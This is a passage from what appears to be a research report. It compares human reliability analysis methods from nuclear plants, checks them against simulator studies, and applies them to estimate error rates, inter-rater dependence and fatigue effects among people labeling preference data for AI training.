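The first three estimates are low because the team assumed that crews would diagnose the situation correctly once they were following emergency procedures, but the crews had to keep interpreting what they saw while they worked through the steps. For the last task, the team included diagnosis but allowed the crews too little time for it, so its estimate was far too pessimistic.

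No method consistently overestimated or consistently underestimated the probability of error across the 15 tasks. This is awkward for regulators, who sometimes use a simple method as a first screen, assuming that its estimates, if wrong, will be too high.

The teams did somewhat better at ranking the tasks. Their pooled estimates for the burst tube put the four hardest tasks in the right order, though they hardly separated the five easier ones. Individual teams often got the order wrong. Some gave very different tasks nearly the same probability, even when their own written analysis described one as much harder.

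The last row of the table also provides evidence about dependence, which is how much one error raises the chance of another. Most teams followed THERP's rule that a crew is more likely to fail if it has just failed, so they predicted trouble for the seven crews that started feed and bleed too late to keep the steam generators from drying out. All seven still started it before the reactor would have been damaged. The NRC suggests that analysts pay more attention to new information that reaches people after their first mistake, and less to fixed facts such as whether the same crew is doing both tasks.

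A test with 14 crews can expose a bad estimate for a hard task, but it provides little evidence about an easy one. If none of the 14 fails, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.13, so two analysts' estimates could differ by a factor of 1,000 and both be consistent with the result. The test therefore can't show whether the very small probabilities in the methods' tables, such as SPAR-H's 0.001 for a routine action, are about right.

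### Different analysts, same method

Only one method in the Norwegian study was used by two teams, so much of the disagreement could have come from either the methods or the people using them. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) separated the two by assigning each of four methods to at least two of its nine teams. The teams could visit the American plant, watch a crew train and interview the trainers, as they would in ordinary work.

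The US HRA Empirical Study had only four crews. Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014), in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, report that all four failed the hardest task, three failed the next hardest, and none failed the other two tasks with results. Most analysis teams ranked the tasks correctly, apart from some confusion over the two hardest. This ranking was fairly easy to get right because failure rates differed so much between the two hard tasks and the two easy ones. Many teams again underestimated the probability of failure on the hardest task.

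Teams using the same method usually produced estimates within a factor of ten of each other. The estimates agreed better than in the earlier study in Norway, perhaps because of the plant visits, or because some of the analysts had taken part in that study and most knew its results. The SPAR-H estimates were the least consistent.

The two SPAR-H teams show how this can happen. In one task, a reading for the flow of water to the steam generators was misleading. Both teams noticed, but one counted it as complexity, which has a maximum multiplier of 5, and the other as an interface problem, which has a maximum of 50. Forester and colleagues considered both choices reasonable. For the easiest task, a burst tube with no complications, one team multiplied the chance of a wrong diagnosis by 5 for complexity and the other by 0.1, a 50-fold difference. The team that chose 5 had studied in more detail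 how the accident might unfold, yet its final estimates barely distinguished the easy tasks from the hard ones.

Agreement could also be misleading, because two teams might reach similar totals while disagreeing over whether the crew was more likely to misunderstand the problem or to carry out the response badly. For one fairly difficult task, an ASEP team attributed almost all the risk to carrying out the response, although the difficulty lay in the diagnosis. Forester and colleagues call the similarity of such totals "somewhat serendipitous". A plant that relied on the wrong breakdown might spend money on simpler controls when its operators needed clearer displays.

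Spending more time on the analysis did not reliably improve the predictions. Two teams used ATHEANA, a method in which analysts work out how an accident could mislead a crew and experts then judge the probabilities. One team spent 250 hours and the other 90, and both were too optimistic about the two hardest tasks. Teams also differed in how they used information from interviews. For another task, both ASEP teams heard the same account of the crews' training. One decided that the training would help and gave a fairly low probability of misdiagnosis, while the other thought the accident was too difficult for the training to help much and gave a very high one. None of the crews let the accident reach the point where that task arose, so nobody knows which team was right.

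### Factors that overlap

Some of these disagreements arise because the factors overlap, as complexity and the interface did for the SPAR-H teams. Overlap can also lead an analyst to count one difficulty twice.

The same problem can distort the multipliers before an analyst uses them. Suppose that hurried workers make errors 6% of the time and unhurried workers 2%, and that stress has no effect, but that 80% of stressed workers are hurried, compared with 20% of relaxed ones. Stressed workers would then make errors in 5.2% of their tasks and relaxed workers in 2.8%, so stress would seem to multiply the error rate by about 1.9. An analyst who applied that figure along with the multiplier of 3 for hurry would predict an error rate of about 11% for workers who are both stressed and hurried, when their real rate is 6%. Adding the effects instead of multiplying them would give nearly 8%, which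 is still too high.

*Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* (Baweja, Coles and colleagues, 2023), a review for the NRC, found that most of the main methods assume the factors are independent. One exception is SLIM, in which experts rate tasks on several scales and must merge any two that are too closely correlated. Another is the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM), which the psychologist Erik Hollnagel published in 1998. CREAM lists which conditions depend on which. Working conditions, for example, depend on five others, including the time available and the time of day. If four of those five make performance worse, the analyst should count working conditions as making it worse too.

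### Should the effects add or multiply?

Baweja and colleagues also interviewed eight people who had developed or studied HRA methods, and asked why most methods multiply the effects of different factors. The interviewees said this was largely a habit inherited from THERP, and that multiplying tends to give higher and therefore more cautious estimates. None offered a strong mathematical reason.

The limited experimental evidence tends to support adding the effects of separate factors. Studies of heat and noise, for instance, have generally found that the two together do about as much harm as the sum of their separate effects, and very rarely more. In two studies of job performance, ability and conscientiousness each contributed, with no sign that one changed the effect of the other. But most experiments have tested at most two factors at a time, and a real task may involve five or six.

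All but one of the people interviewed nevertheless believed that the factors are interdependent, and Baweja and colleagues conclude that multiplication might be appropriate after all. But interdependence is a reason to multiply only if one factor makes another more harmful. If factors merely tend to occur together, like stress and hurry in the invented workplace, multiplying makes the double counting worse. Baweja and colleagues recommend experiments that vary three factors together, which could show how often one factor makes another more harmful.

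IDHEAS-ECA adds most of its effects, but Baweja and colleagues found in a simulation that its formula still gave some error probabilities above 1. This happened in about 1% to nearly half of the simulated cases, depending on which mental step was at risk. They also found no support in the other methods for the way IDHEAS-ECA singles out three factors to set the starting probability, though they do not rule out that it is correct.

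### How much data would it take?

The numbers in these methods come mostly from conventional nuclear plants. In *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026) ask how uncertain the estimates become for new types of small, highly automated reactors, which have few records.

They use Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of possible values and narrows it as data come in. Suppose an analyst starts by treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible for a task. After two errors in 100 attempts, there is a 90% chance that the true rate lies between about 0.8% and 6%. After 20 errors in 1,000 attempts, the range shrinks to between about 1.4% and 2.9%.

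Radziszewski and Sakurahara applied this reasoning to a simplified version of IDHEAS-ECA, in which two factors set the starting probability and two others modify it. They used 21 made-up records, with many for mild conditions and few or none for severe ones, as in the NRC's real database. In the three cases they calculated, the top of the 90% range for the final error probability was 1.9 to 3.6 times the bottom. Where a condition had fewer than three records, the ratio could reach 5 to 10.

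The approach also shows where new data would help most. In one case, nearly all the uncertainty came from a single condition that had no records, so more data on the other conditions would have reduced it very little. An organization that can observe people only a limited number of times could use this calculation to decide which conditions to observe.

These ranges are probably too narrow to reflect the total error, because they assume that the formula is correct and that the analyst has identified the right conditions. In the American study, two teams using the same method on the same task could differ by a factor of ten. More data on each factor would not have helped the SPAR-H teams decide whether to call a misleading reading a complexity problem or an interface problem. The researchers are now applying their approach to the full method and the real database.

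### Can a list of factors explain an error?

Some critics think these methods have a more basic problem than missing data. Hollnagel argued in CREAM that the conditions of work cannot be independent of one another even in principle, and that an analyst should consider the situation as a whole. In CREAM, the analyst therefore counts the conditions that help and those that hinder, and uses the counts to judge how much control people have over their work, from "strategic" at best to "scrambled" at worst. Hollnagel later argued that people succeed and fail in the same way, by adjusting to circumstances. On this view, an error is not a separate kind of event triggered by bad conditions, and a list of conditions with a number beside each one will not explain how it happened.

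The Norwegian crews give this argument some support. When the water-level readings failed, the crews had enough time and the correct readings were available, but many were so absorbed in the procedure for restoring the water supply that they did not question the levels. The NRC describes only one crew as a "real" success. Its reactor operator kept the overall goal in mind, watched the levels closely and realized that some of the readings were false. Another crew got stuck in a long meeting. The delay contributed to a rise in reactor pressure, and high pressure is a separate signal to start feed and bleed, so the crew started it. No multiplier for poor teamwork would have predicted that poor teamwork would help bring about the right action.

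Methods that start from the whole system have not clearly solved the problem, however. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors and Ergonomics* compares three such methods, STPA, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS. STPA identified the most risks, but all three had only weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no statistically significant difference between them.

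Many practitioners accept that the estimates are rough but say this matters less than critics suppose. Several developers interviewed by Baweja and colleagues wanted less emphasis on numbers, and saw a very high error probability mainly as a sign that the task needs changing. They also pointed out that an imprecise estimate does no harm if the error adds little to the overall risk.

This reply is reasonable, but it depends on analysts finding the right weak points, which they do not always do. In the American study, several teams correctly predicted that the written procedures would cause trouble. Some blamed the wording, such as instructions that combined "and" with "or". The crews actually struggled with what the procedures told them to do and how long it took to reach the relevant step, so rewording the instructions would not have helped much.

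Analysts were best at predicting operators' errors when they described in detail how a crew might go wrong before choosing any numbers. In the Norwegian study, these descriptions often matched what the crews later did, but they did not make the probabilities more accurate because the methods lacked a reliable way to turn a good description into a number.

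## A worked reliability analysis of one preference comparison

Searches have found no published HRA of a preference comparison, or of any other task in which people oversee AI. The closest published case is *Categorization Errors for Data Entry in Maintenance Work-Orders*, in which Sexton, Hodkiewicz and Brundage analyze factory technicians who repair a machine and then have to file the job under one of a database's fixed categories. Like raters, these technicians turn a messy judgment into a label that a computer may later learn from.

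Sexton and colleagues split the job into steps, such as recalling symptoms, identifying causes and finding the right category on the screen. They listed nine possible errors, including giving up the search and settling for a familiar category, and twelve conditions that could contribute to them. They then took starting error probabilities from CREAM, Hollnagel's method: 0.2 for a faulty diagnosis, 0.03 for a missed action and 0.0005 for acting on the wrong object. They did not calculate final probabilities, because CREAM's standard conditions were too coarse for six of the twelve on their list and the calculation needed data from real workplaces. They also note that Hollnagel now considers CREAM obsolete.

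The calculation below applies the analysis they began for a technician to a rater, and continues it to a final number. It is only an illustration, because the conditions are invented and the multipliers come from work on nuclear plants.

### Five steps and how each can fail

Suppose a user asks for a program that reads a year of bank transactions and totals the spending for each month. Answer A has 180 lines and works. Answer B has 220 lines and tidier comments, one of which describes how it handles refunds. But its code adds refunds to the spending when it should subtract them.

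The rater's instructions put correctness first and clarity second, so A is the right choice. The rater has 12 minutes, which is about the minimum a competent person would need. The answers appear in two narrow panes that scroll separately, and the rater cannot run the code.

| Step | Example of a failure | Cognitive failure mode | Conditions that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read both answers | Skips the part of B that deals with refunds | Detection | Time, length, scrolling |
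| Find defects | Reads the faulty line without noticing anything wrong | Detection | Nothing on the screen points to the fault; skill in the language |
| Understand their weight | Notices the fault but thinks it affects only a few transactions | Understanding | Code and request are far apart on the screen |
| Choose | Knows that B's totals are wrong but prefers its tidy comments | Decisionmaking | Unclear or competing criteria |
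| Enter the choice | Decides on A and clicks B | Action execution | Button layout, haste |

The second row could arguably go under understanding, because a rater cannot notice that a line of code is wrong without understanding what the line does, whereas an operator can see that a gauge reads 40 without knowing what that means. The NRC acknowledges that the boundary between detection and understanding can be ambiguous. Its usual test is whether the person has already gathered the information correctly and still has to make sense of it. By that test, reading the line is detection, and everything after that is understanding. The table lists the step under detection because the rater is searching for something that no alarm or instruction points out, and the NRC's tables have an entry for that kind of search.

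### The SPAR-H estimate

SPAR-H needs less detail. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) defines diagnosis broadly enough to cover all the thinking in a task, from interpreting complicated information to simply deciding to act. The first four steps are therefore diagnosis, with a nominal HEP of 0.01, and the click is the action, with a nominal HEP of 0.001.

An analyst might rate three factors as worse than normal:

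- Available time is barely adequate (×10), because the rater has just enough time and no margin.
- Complexity is moderate (×2), because the rater has several things to keep track of and some ambiguity to resolve.
- The interface is poor (×10), because the rater can't see the request and the relevant parts of both answers together.

The other five factors stay at normal. Whaley and colleagues advise analysts to adjust a factor only if they know enough to judge it and it clearly affects performance.

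The multipliers come to 10 × 2 × 10 = 200. With three negative factors, SPAR-H's correction applies:

HEP = (0.01 × 200) / (0.01 × 199 + 1) = 2 / 2.99 = 0.67

So the rater would fail to reach a sound judgment roughly two times in three. Even if the poor interface makes a wrong click ten times more likely, the probability of a wrong click is only 0.01, and the total probability of error is still 0.67.

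For the same rater and task, adding the effects of the three factors instead of multiplying them raises the nominal HEP by a factor of 1 + 9 + 1 + 9 = 20, which gives an estimate of 0.20. SPAR-H does not allow this, but the limited experimental evidence on combining factors somewhat favors adding.

Both are also above the range SPAR-H analysts normally work in. Whaley and colleagues expect the typical HEP for an operator's response to an accident to be between 0.0001 and 0.1.

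### How much the ratings matter

Whaley and colleagues give an example of double counting that closely fits this rater. A complex task takes longer, so an analyst may be tempted to mark both complexity and time as worse than normal. They advise marking only the main difficulty, unless each causes trouble on its own. The rater is short of time largely because the code is long and intricate, so a careful analyst might drop the complexity rating.

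The table shows how this and other reasonable changes affect the estimate. The multiplied column uses the corrected formula in every row, so SPAR-H's switch between formulas doesn't distort the comparison.

| Ratings | Effects multiplied | Effects added |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Complexity normal | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Time normal | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Interface "missing or misleading" (×50) | 0.91 | 0.60 |
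| Everything normal | 0.01 | 0.01 |

An analyst could defend the fourth row by pointing to B's comment about refunds, since the "misleading" level is for instruments that give inaccurate information and the comment is inaccurate. But the comment is part of what the rater has to judge, whereas an operator uses a control-room gauge to judge something else. SPAR-H therefore has no rule for this case.

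The multiplier of 10 for a poor interface is not fixed either. Boring and Blackman show that the 1995 version of SPAR-H used 5 for an old plant, 3 for a refitted one and 2 for a new one. With a multiplier of 2, the estimate of 0.67 would fall to 0.29.

The time scale fits raters worst. If the rater needed 12 minutes and had 11, SPAR-H would treat the time as inadequate and predict certain failure. That makes sense for a crew that has to start a pump before a tank runs dry, but a rater who has read nine-tenths of the code still submits a choice, and may have found the bug on the first page. For extra time, Whaley and colleagues explain that a diagnosis gets credit only if more than 30 minutes are available. A rater who had 24 minutes for this 12-minute job would get no credit, although doubling the time might help a great deal.

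### Which step is most likely to fail?

IDHEAS-ECA estimates the probability of each failure mode separately, so it can show which failures are most likely. The values below come from the NRC's tables. Time pressure and scattered information are the two modifying factors, and the method adds their effects.

| Failure mode | Starting probability | Weight for time pressure | Weight for scattered information | Estimate |
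|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.05: must search actively, with no obvious cue | 2 | 1.5 | 0.125 |
| Understanding | 0.01: needs a high level of comprehension | 2 | 2 | 0.03 |
| Decisionmaking | 0.01: criteria are hard to assess | 1.15 | none | 0.0115 |
| Action execution | 0.0001: simple action | 3 | none | 0.0003 |

The chance that at least one of these fails is 0.16, and most of that comes from detection. If that is right, a tool that ran the code on sample transactions would help far more than clearer buttons or a longer rulebook. HRA is supposed to provide this kind of practical advice, and the advice would be the same if the total were 0.3 instead of 0.16.

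The total depends heavily on which entry in the NRC's tables the analyst uses to account for the rater working alone. Under staffing, the lack of a peer check has a weight of 1.1, the placeholder for effects that nobody has measured. Under work processes, a lack of peer checking or supervision has a weight of 10 for both detection and action. Using the staffing entry raises the total from 0.16 to 0.17, while using the work processes entry raises it to 0.59.

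These figures also assume that the rater has enough time. IDHEAS-ECA treats running out of time separately. If half of all raters would need more than 12 minutes, the chance of running out is 0.5, and combining that with 0.16 gives 0.58. Like the SPAR-H calculation, this one counts every unfinished reading as a failure.

### When a failed judgment produces the right label

An operator who misdiagnoses a fault will usually do the wrong thing, because most of the available actions are wrong. A rater has only two options, so a rater who missed the bug in B, or hardly read either answer, may still correctly choose A.

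The chance of a wrong label is therefore the HEP multiplied by the chance that a failed judgment leads to the wrong choice. If failed judgments are random guesses, that second number is 0.5, so the expected share of wrong labels can't exceed 50%, however bad the conditions. The SPAR-H estimate of 0.67 then gives 33% wrong labels, and the additive estimate of 0.20 gives 10%.

A coin flip is probably the wrong model for this pair, though. A rater who misses the bug sees two programs that seem to work. The instructions say to consider clarity next, so the rater will probably choose B, which has clearer comments. If 80% of failed judgments end that way, the two estimates become 54% and 16%. If the faulty program had been the untidy one, perhaps only 20% of failed judgments would end in the wrong choice, and the estimates would be 13% and 4%. The raters would be no more careful in that case, but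 more of their failed judgments would end in the right choice.

HRA offers little help in estimating this second number, which determines whether errors are random or systematic. A developer can't work it out from the share of wrong labels either. If 30% of labels are wrong, raters may have failed on 60% of pairs and then guessed, or failed on 37.5% and then chosen the more polished answer four times in five. Only the preference for polish would bias the reward model toward one kind of answer.

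Asking raters to mark the line that decided their choice would help show whether a correct label came from sound judgment. A rater who picks A but can't point to the refund bug has given a correct label without sound judgment. Counting these cases as well as wrong labels would give a figure to compare with a human error probability (HEP), which counting wrong labels alone does not.

### Comparing the estimates with agreement between raters

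Published preference datasets seldom show which labels are wrong, but many show how often raters agree. If two raters err independently and at the same rate e, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = (1 − e)² + e²

Error rates of 33% and 10% would therefore lead to agreement on 56% and 82% of pairs.

Zhang and colleagues' two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, had kappas of 0.27 and 0.39. If raters had only two options and used them equally often, those kappas would mean that two raters agreed on about 64% and 70% of pairs, respectively. This conversion is rough because raters could also record ties and degrees of preference. OpenAI's screening standard for InstructGPT raters, 75%, is close to these figures. All three percentages fall between the two predictions.

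This resemblance does not validate the method. Most of the disputes that Zhang's team examined had nothing to do with faults in the answers, and the pairs were general requests, mostly nothing like 400 lines of code. Some defensible set of ratings would also make SPAR-H match almost any dataset, because it predicts 99% agreement when every factor is normal and 50% when the interface is misleading.

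A fair test would require analysts to rate the conditions and publish their predictions before anyone counted the errors, as the teams did in the Norwegian simulator study. It would also need pairs with a known right answer.

### A second rater as a safeguard

In HRA terms, a second rater provides a chance of recovery. If the two raters disagree, the developer knows that something may be wrong and can ask a third person or discard the pair, but an error that both make goes undetected. The value of a second rater therefore depends on how often both make the same error, which HRA treats as dependence.

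THERP has five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the chance that a second task fails if the first has failed. In these formulas, k is the second task's ordinary chance of failure. The table applies the formulas to two raters who each choose wrongly 20% of the time.

| Dependence | Formula | Chance that the second errs if the first did | Both wrong | Raters agree | Share of agreed labels that are wrong |
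|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.20 | 4% | 68% | 6% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.24 | 4.8% | 70% | 7% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.31 | 6.3% | 73% | 9% |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.60 | 12% | 84% | 14% |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 20% | 100% | 20% |

In each successive row of the table, the raters agree more often, but a larger share of the labels they agree on is wrong. A developer who saw agreement rise from 68% to 84% after a new training course might conclude that the course had made the raters more accurate, when it had only taught them to make the same mistakes.

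Dependence also makes agreement rates harder to interpret. We would expect 62% agreement from independent raters who err 25% of the time, but also from moderately dependent raters who err 33% of the time.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that all five formulas are versions of a single one:

P(second fails, given that the first failed) = a + (1 − a) × k

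Here a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. THERP sets it at 0.05 for low dependence, 0.14 for moderate and 0.5 for high. When two raters have the same error rate, a is also the correlation between their errors.

Those three values have no documented basis. The THERP handbook recommended revising them once data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park have begun to measure a by having student operators start up a simulated reactor. Across eight pairs of actions, their estimates ranged from 20% to 100%, all well above THERP's value for moderate dependence.

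These estimates are preliminary and probably too high. Each is based on 12 to 16 trials, and in every pair both actions failed together in only one or two trials. Yang and Park also had to assume an error rate for the case without dependence, and they used SPAR-H's value of 0.001. In the pair with the lowest estimate, the second action failed in 20% of the trials in which the first had failed. If students would have failed the second action 10% of the time anyway, the estimate would drop from 20% to 11%.

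The figures also describe two actions by the same person, so they can't be used for two raters judging the same pair. A developer could use the same formula to measure the dependence between raters directly. Suppose two raters judge 1,000 pairs with known answers, each is wrong on 200, and both are wrong on 80. The second rater's error rate is then 40% on the pairs that the first got wrong, compared with 20% overall. This gives a = (0.4 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.25, which lies between moderate and high dependence.

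### Why separate raters make the same mistakes

HRA methods mostly explain dependence as the effect of one failure on the next. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) directs the analyst to check whether two tasks share a system, a location, people, procedures or a period of time, and then to work out how failing the first would change the conditions for the second. For instance, a crew that has misread the situation may base its next decision on the same misreading.

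This is a fairly good description of a reviewer who sees the first rater's choice. SPAR-H's rule for such checkers assumes at least moderate dependence for the second checker and at least high dependence for any later ones. Whaley and colleagues found that analysts were applying the rule too widely. Whaley and colleagues limit it to people who look over the worker's shoulder, and to cases where the relationship gives reason to expect dependence, such as a checker who knows and trusts the worker and has no form to fill in. By the same reasoning, a developer could weaken the dependence by hiding the first choice and requiring the reviewer to record a reason.

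When two raters work separately, however, the first rater's error doesn't affect the second, who never learns of it. Their errors coincide because both face the same false comment, vague instruction and missing button for running the code. Whaley and colleagues recommend that analysts account for such shared conditions by adjusting the factors for every task those conditions affect. That would raise both raters' error rates but still treat their errors on any given pair as independent.

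Even that may not be enough, because some pairs are harder than others. Suppose each rater has a 5% chance of error on the easy half of the pairs and a 35% chance on the hard half, so each is wrong 20% of the time overall. If their errors on any one pair are independent, both are wrong on 6.25% of pairs across the dataset, almost exactly what THERP's formula gives for moderate dependence. This can happen even if the two raters have never met and had different training.

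### When more raters help

The usual remedy for individual mistakes is to add raters and take a majority vote. With the mixture of easy and hard pairs just described, a majority vote of five raters is wrong on about 12% of pairs, twice as often as it would be if every pair were equally hard.

The correlation between two raters' errors is not enough to predict what a larger panel would do. In each of two imaginary datasets, the average rater is wrong on 20% of pairs and the correlation between raters' errors is 0.25.

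- In the first dataset, half of the pairs are so easy that nobody gets them wrong. On the other half, each rater has a 40% chance of error.
- In the second, one pair in ten is a trap that fools 80% of raters, like a polished program with a hidden bug. On the rest, each rater has a 13% chance of error.

| | One rater | Two raters both wrong | Majority of 5 wrong | Majority of 101 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
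| Hard pairs | 20% | 8% | 16% | 1% |
| Trap pairs | 20% | 8% | 11% | 10% |

With five raters, the second dataset looks better. With 101, the majority is almost always right in the first dataset but still gets every trap wrong in the second. To correct those errors, the developer would need to change what raters can see or do, for example by letting them run the code.

To tell which situation applies, a developer needs many people to judge the same pairs, so that it can measure how error rates vary from pair to pair. Two judgments per pair would give identical results in both datasets.

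### What does not carry over from the control room

The nominal HEPs apply to people with more experience than many raters have. In SPAR-H, normal experience means more than six months of relevant work or training, though Whaley and colleagues say not to treat this as a firm limit. A rater on a six-week contract would usually count as inexperienced. An analyst could adjust for inexperience, but the estimate would then depend on another multiplier taken from nuclear plants.

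Control-room crews also follow written procedures that plants have tested in advance. Rating guidelines are often closer to what the NRC calls an ambiguous or confusing procedure, which has a weight of 5 for understanding and for decisionmaking. The analyst can't simply add that weight, because the decisionmaking estimate above already includes a starting value for criteria that are hard to assess, and the NRC tells analysts not to count the same difficulty again under procedures. That advice works when the vagueness is in either the task or the instructions, but it is hard to apply to a preference comparison, where the instructions largely define the task.

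A third difference is that operators can often tell whether an action worked. If they open the wrong valve, a water level keeps falling or an alarm sounds, which can make them rethink. A rater who picks the program with the refund bug sees no sign of the mistake. Whaley and colleagues list missing feedback and misleading feedback among the reasons to expect one error to follow another. A rater who wrongly believes that detailed comments are a sign of reliable code could therefore repeat the mistake for weeks.

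Many comparisons also have no right answer. If both programs worked and differed only in style, SPAR-H could predict at most how often raters would misread an answer or click the wrong button.

Finally, rating errors, unlike serious failures in nuclear plants, are common enough to count directly. If a developer mixes 500 pairs with known answers into the ordinary work and raters get 100 of them wrong, the true error rate on such pairs is probably between 17% and 23%. None of the calculations above is nearly that precise. The developer could also repeat the count with a longer time limit or a better screen to measure how each change affects the error rate. Counting errors this way works only for pairs whose answers someone already knows. When a model writes code that no available expert can reliably check, the developer has to estimate the error rate some other way.

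## What annotation records show about fatigue, drift and inconsistency

Some rating platforms log who gave each label and when, and some datasets contain the same item twice. Researchers can search these records for the effects that HRA predicts, such as more errors from tired or hurried raters, without interfering with anyone's work. They have few earlier figures to build on. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) simulates tired raters, but a literature search found no figures for how fatigue affects particular labeling tasks. The simulation therefore assumes that fatigue may set in after 50 labels, and in one example performance drops by 2% at each new level of fatigue.

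### A labeling project that lost agreement

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) recorded the time of every label that three students gave to 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The students were native speakers and marked each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to classify. After training on 65 tweets, they worked through seven batches of 500 at their own pace, and the software hid each student's labels from the others.

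Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The steepest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. This version of kappa assumes that chance alone would spread labels evenly over the categories. With five categories, the fall from 0.92 to 0.60 means that agreement between a pair of raters dropped from about 94% of tweets to 68%.

If every disagreement came from independent errors on a choice between two labels, each rater's error rate would have risen from about 3% to 20%. That sixfold rise is larger than SPAR-H's multiplier of 5 for degraded fitness and much larger than HEART's 1.1 for disrupted sleep. But the disagreements should not all be counted as errors. The students mostly disagreed over whether a tweet was negative or neutral (1,448 conflicting pairs of labels, compared with 420 for positive or neutral). Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute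 this to the indirect and ironic style of much political comment in Setswana, so both labels may often be defensible.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the later disagreements were of the same kind. One passage describes growing confusion between negative and neutral, which could mean that the students' standards had moved apart. Another describes that confusion as stable and attributes the decline to a broad increase in confusion across all pairs of labels, which would look more like carelessness.

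The students also gave the same label several times in a row more often as the project went on. Their average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, and the trend was clear for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labeling on "autopilot", but runs also get longer when one label becomes more common. The finished dataset is about 43% neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive, and shuffling labels in those proportions would give an average run of 1.6. If a batch were 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive, the average would be 1.85 even if the students read carefully. Shuffling each student's own labels within a batch would give a fairer baseline.

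Speed did not explain the decline. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but most of the speed-up came between the first two batches, when agreement was stable. The students also spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed over as on the others. Tweet length made little difference either, with a kappa of 0.77 for the shortest tweets and 0.73 for the longest.

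An HRA analyst who knew that the students had coursework to do would probably have expected some decline, because fatigue and stress both raise the estimated error probability. The analyst might also have expected hurried labels to be worse, but they were not. This is only weak evidence against the time factors in HRA, which concern whether people have enough time, because the students had no time limit for each tweet and practice makes people faster. The result for length is also weak evidence against the complexity factors. A short ironic tweet can be harder to classify than a long plain one, and IDHEAS-ECA has an entry for ambiguous criteria that fits the negative-neutral boundary much better than a word count does.

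### Why did raters agree when they worked at the same time?

The best predictor of agreement was how much time passed between the first and last student's label for the same tweet:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who labeled a tweet together were in a similar state of mind and read borderline cases similarly. As the semester went on, the students had to spread their labeling over more days because of coursework. The fifth batch overlapped with the tests at the end of the quarter. The seventh took a month, and two students finished it the day before the university paused non-academic activities ahead of exams.

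This explanation is plausible, but the time gap, the batch and the exam season all changed together. The average gap was under a day in the first two batches and over 20 days in the last. If only the gap mattered, a batch with every gap over a day would have a kappa of about 0.65, close to the final batch's 0.60. But tweets with short gaps would also show better agreement if only the batch mattered, because the short gaps were in the early batches. Comparing tweets with short and long gaps within a single batch would help separate the effects of gap and batch, but the table pools all the batches.

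It is also odd that the first row has 901 tweets, because people who spend 10 or 20 seconds on each tweet can stay within a minute of one another for hundreds of tweets only if they start at the same time and keep almost the same pace. The students may have been in the same room, and the log would not record whether they talked. Shared energy levels can't easily explain why kappa drops from 0.98 to 0.80 within the first hour and then stays level for the rest of the day.

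An HRA analyst would treat raters working side by side as a case of dependence, which is separate from HRA's fatigue, time and complexity factors. The analyst would expect these raters to agree more, and would not take their agreement as proof of accuracy.

The project had no answer key, so nobody knows whether the early labels were better than the later ones. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend having all raters finish each batch within a set window. That would probably raise kappa, but it could do so by leading raters to make the same mistakes. Adding some tweets whose labels experts had already settled would show whether accuracy improved too.

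### Raters who disagree with themselves

Asking the same person the same question twice removes differences between people as a source of disagreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them came back three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

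If each participant had a settled preference and departed from it independently on each occasion, they would have to do so 20% of the time to produce that result. By comparison, two different people agreed on very roughly 64% and 70% of pairs in the datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined. Some apparent disagreement between people may therefore come from individuals changing their minds. The evidence is thin, though, because there were only ten participants, and some of the 24 mismatches may be ties instead of reversals, since participants could also answer "about the same".

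Participants were more consistent when they had called one answer "much" better (74%) than when they had called it "slightly" better (59%). HRA's complexity factors would predict this, since close judgments are harder, but with only 75 comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

Raters' consistency seems to depend a great deal on what they have to judge. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), raters marked errors in descriptions of video clips and then marked some of the clips again. For Italian, a rater's kappa with their own earlier tags was 0.66 for English-sounding phrasing but 0.19 for a missing name. IDHEAS-ECA would have predicted that contrast, because an awkward phrase is visible, while nothing on the screen points to an omission. It would not have predicted that raters would be more consistent about actions attributed to the wrong character (0.63) than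 about wrong characters in general (0.28). Each of these figures is based on a few dozen tags at most.

Familiarity with the criteria doesn't guarantee consistency either. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, studied an expert reader who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels the reader had invented, such as "disruption" or "return". The reader did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa between readings was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their labels.

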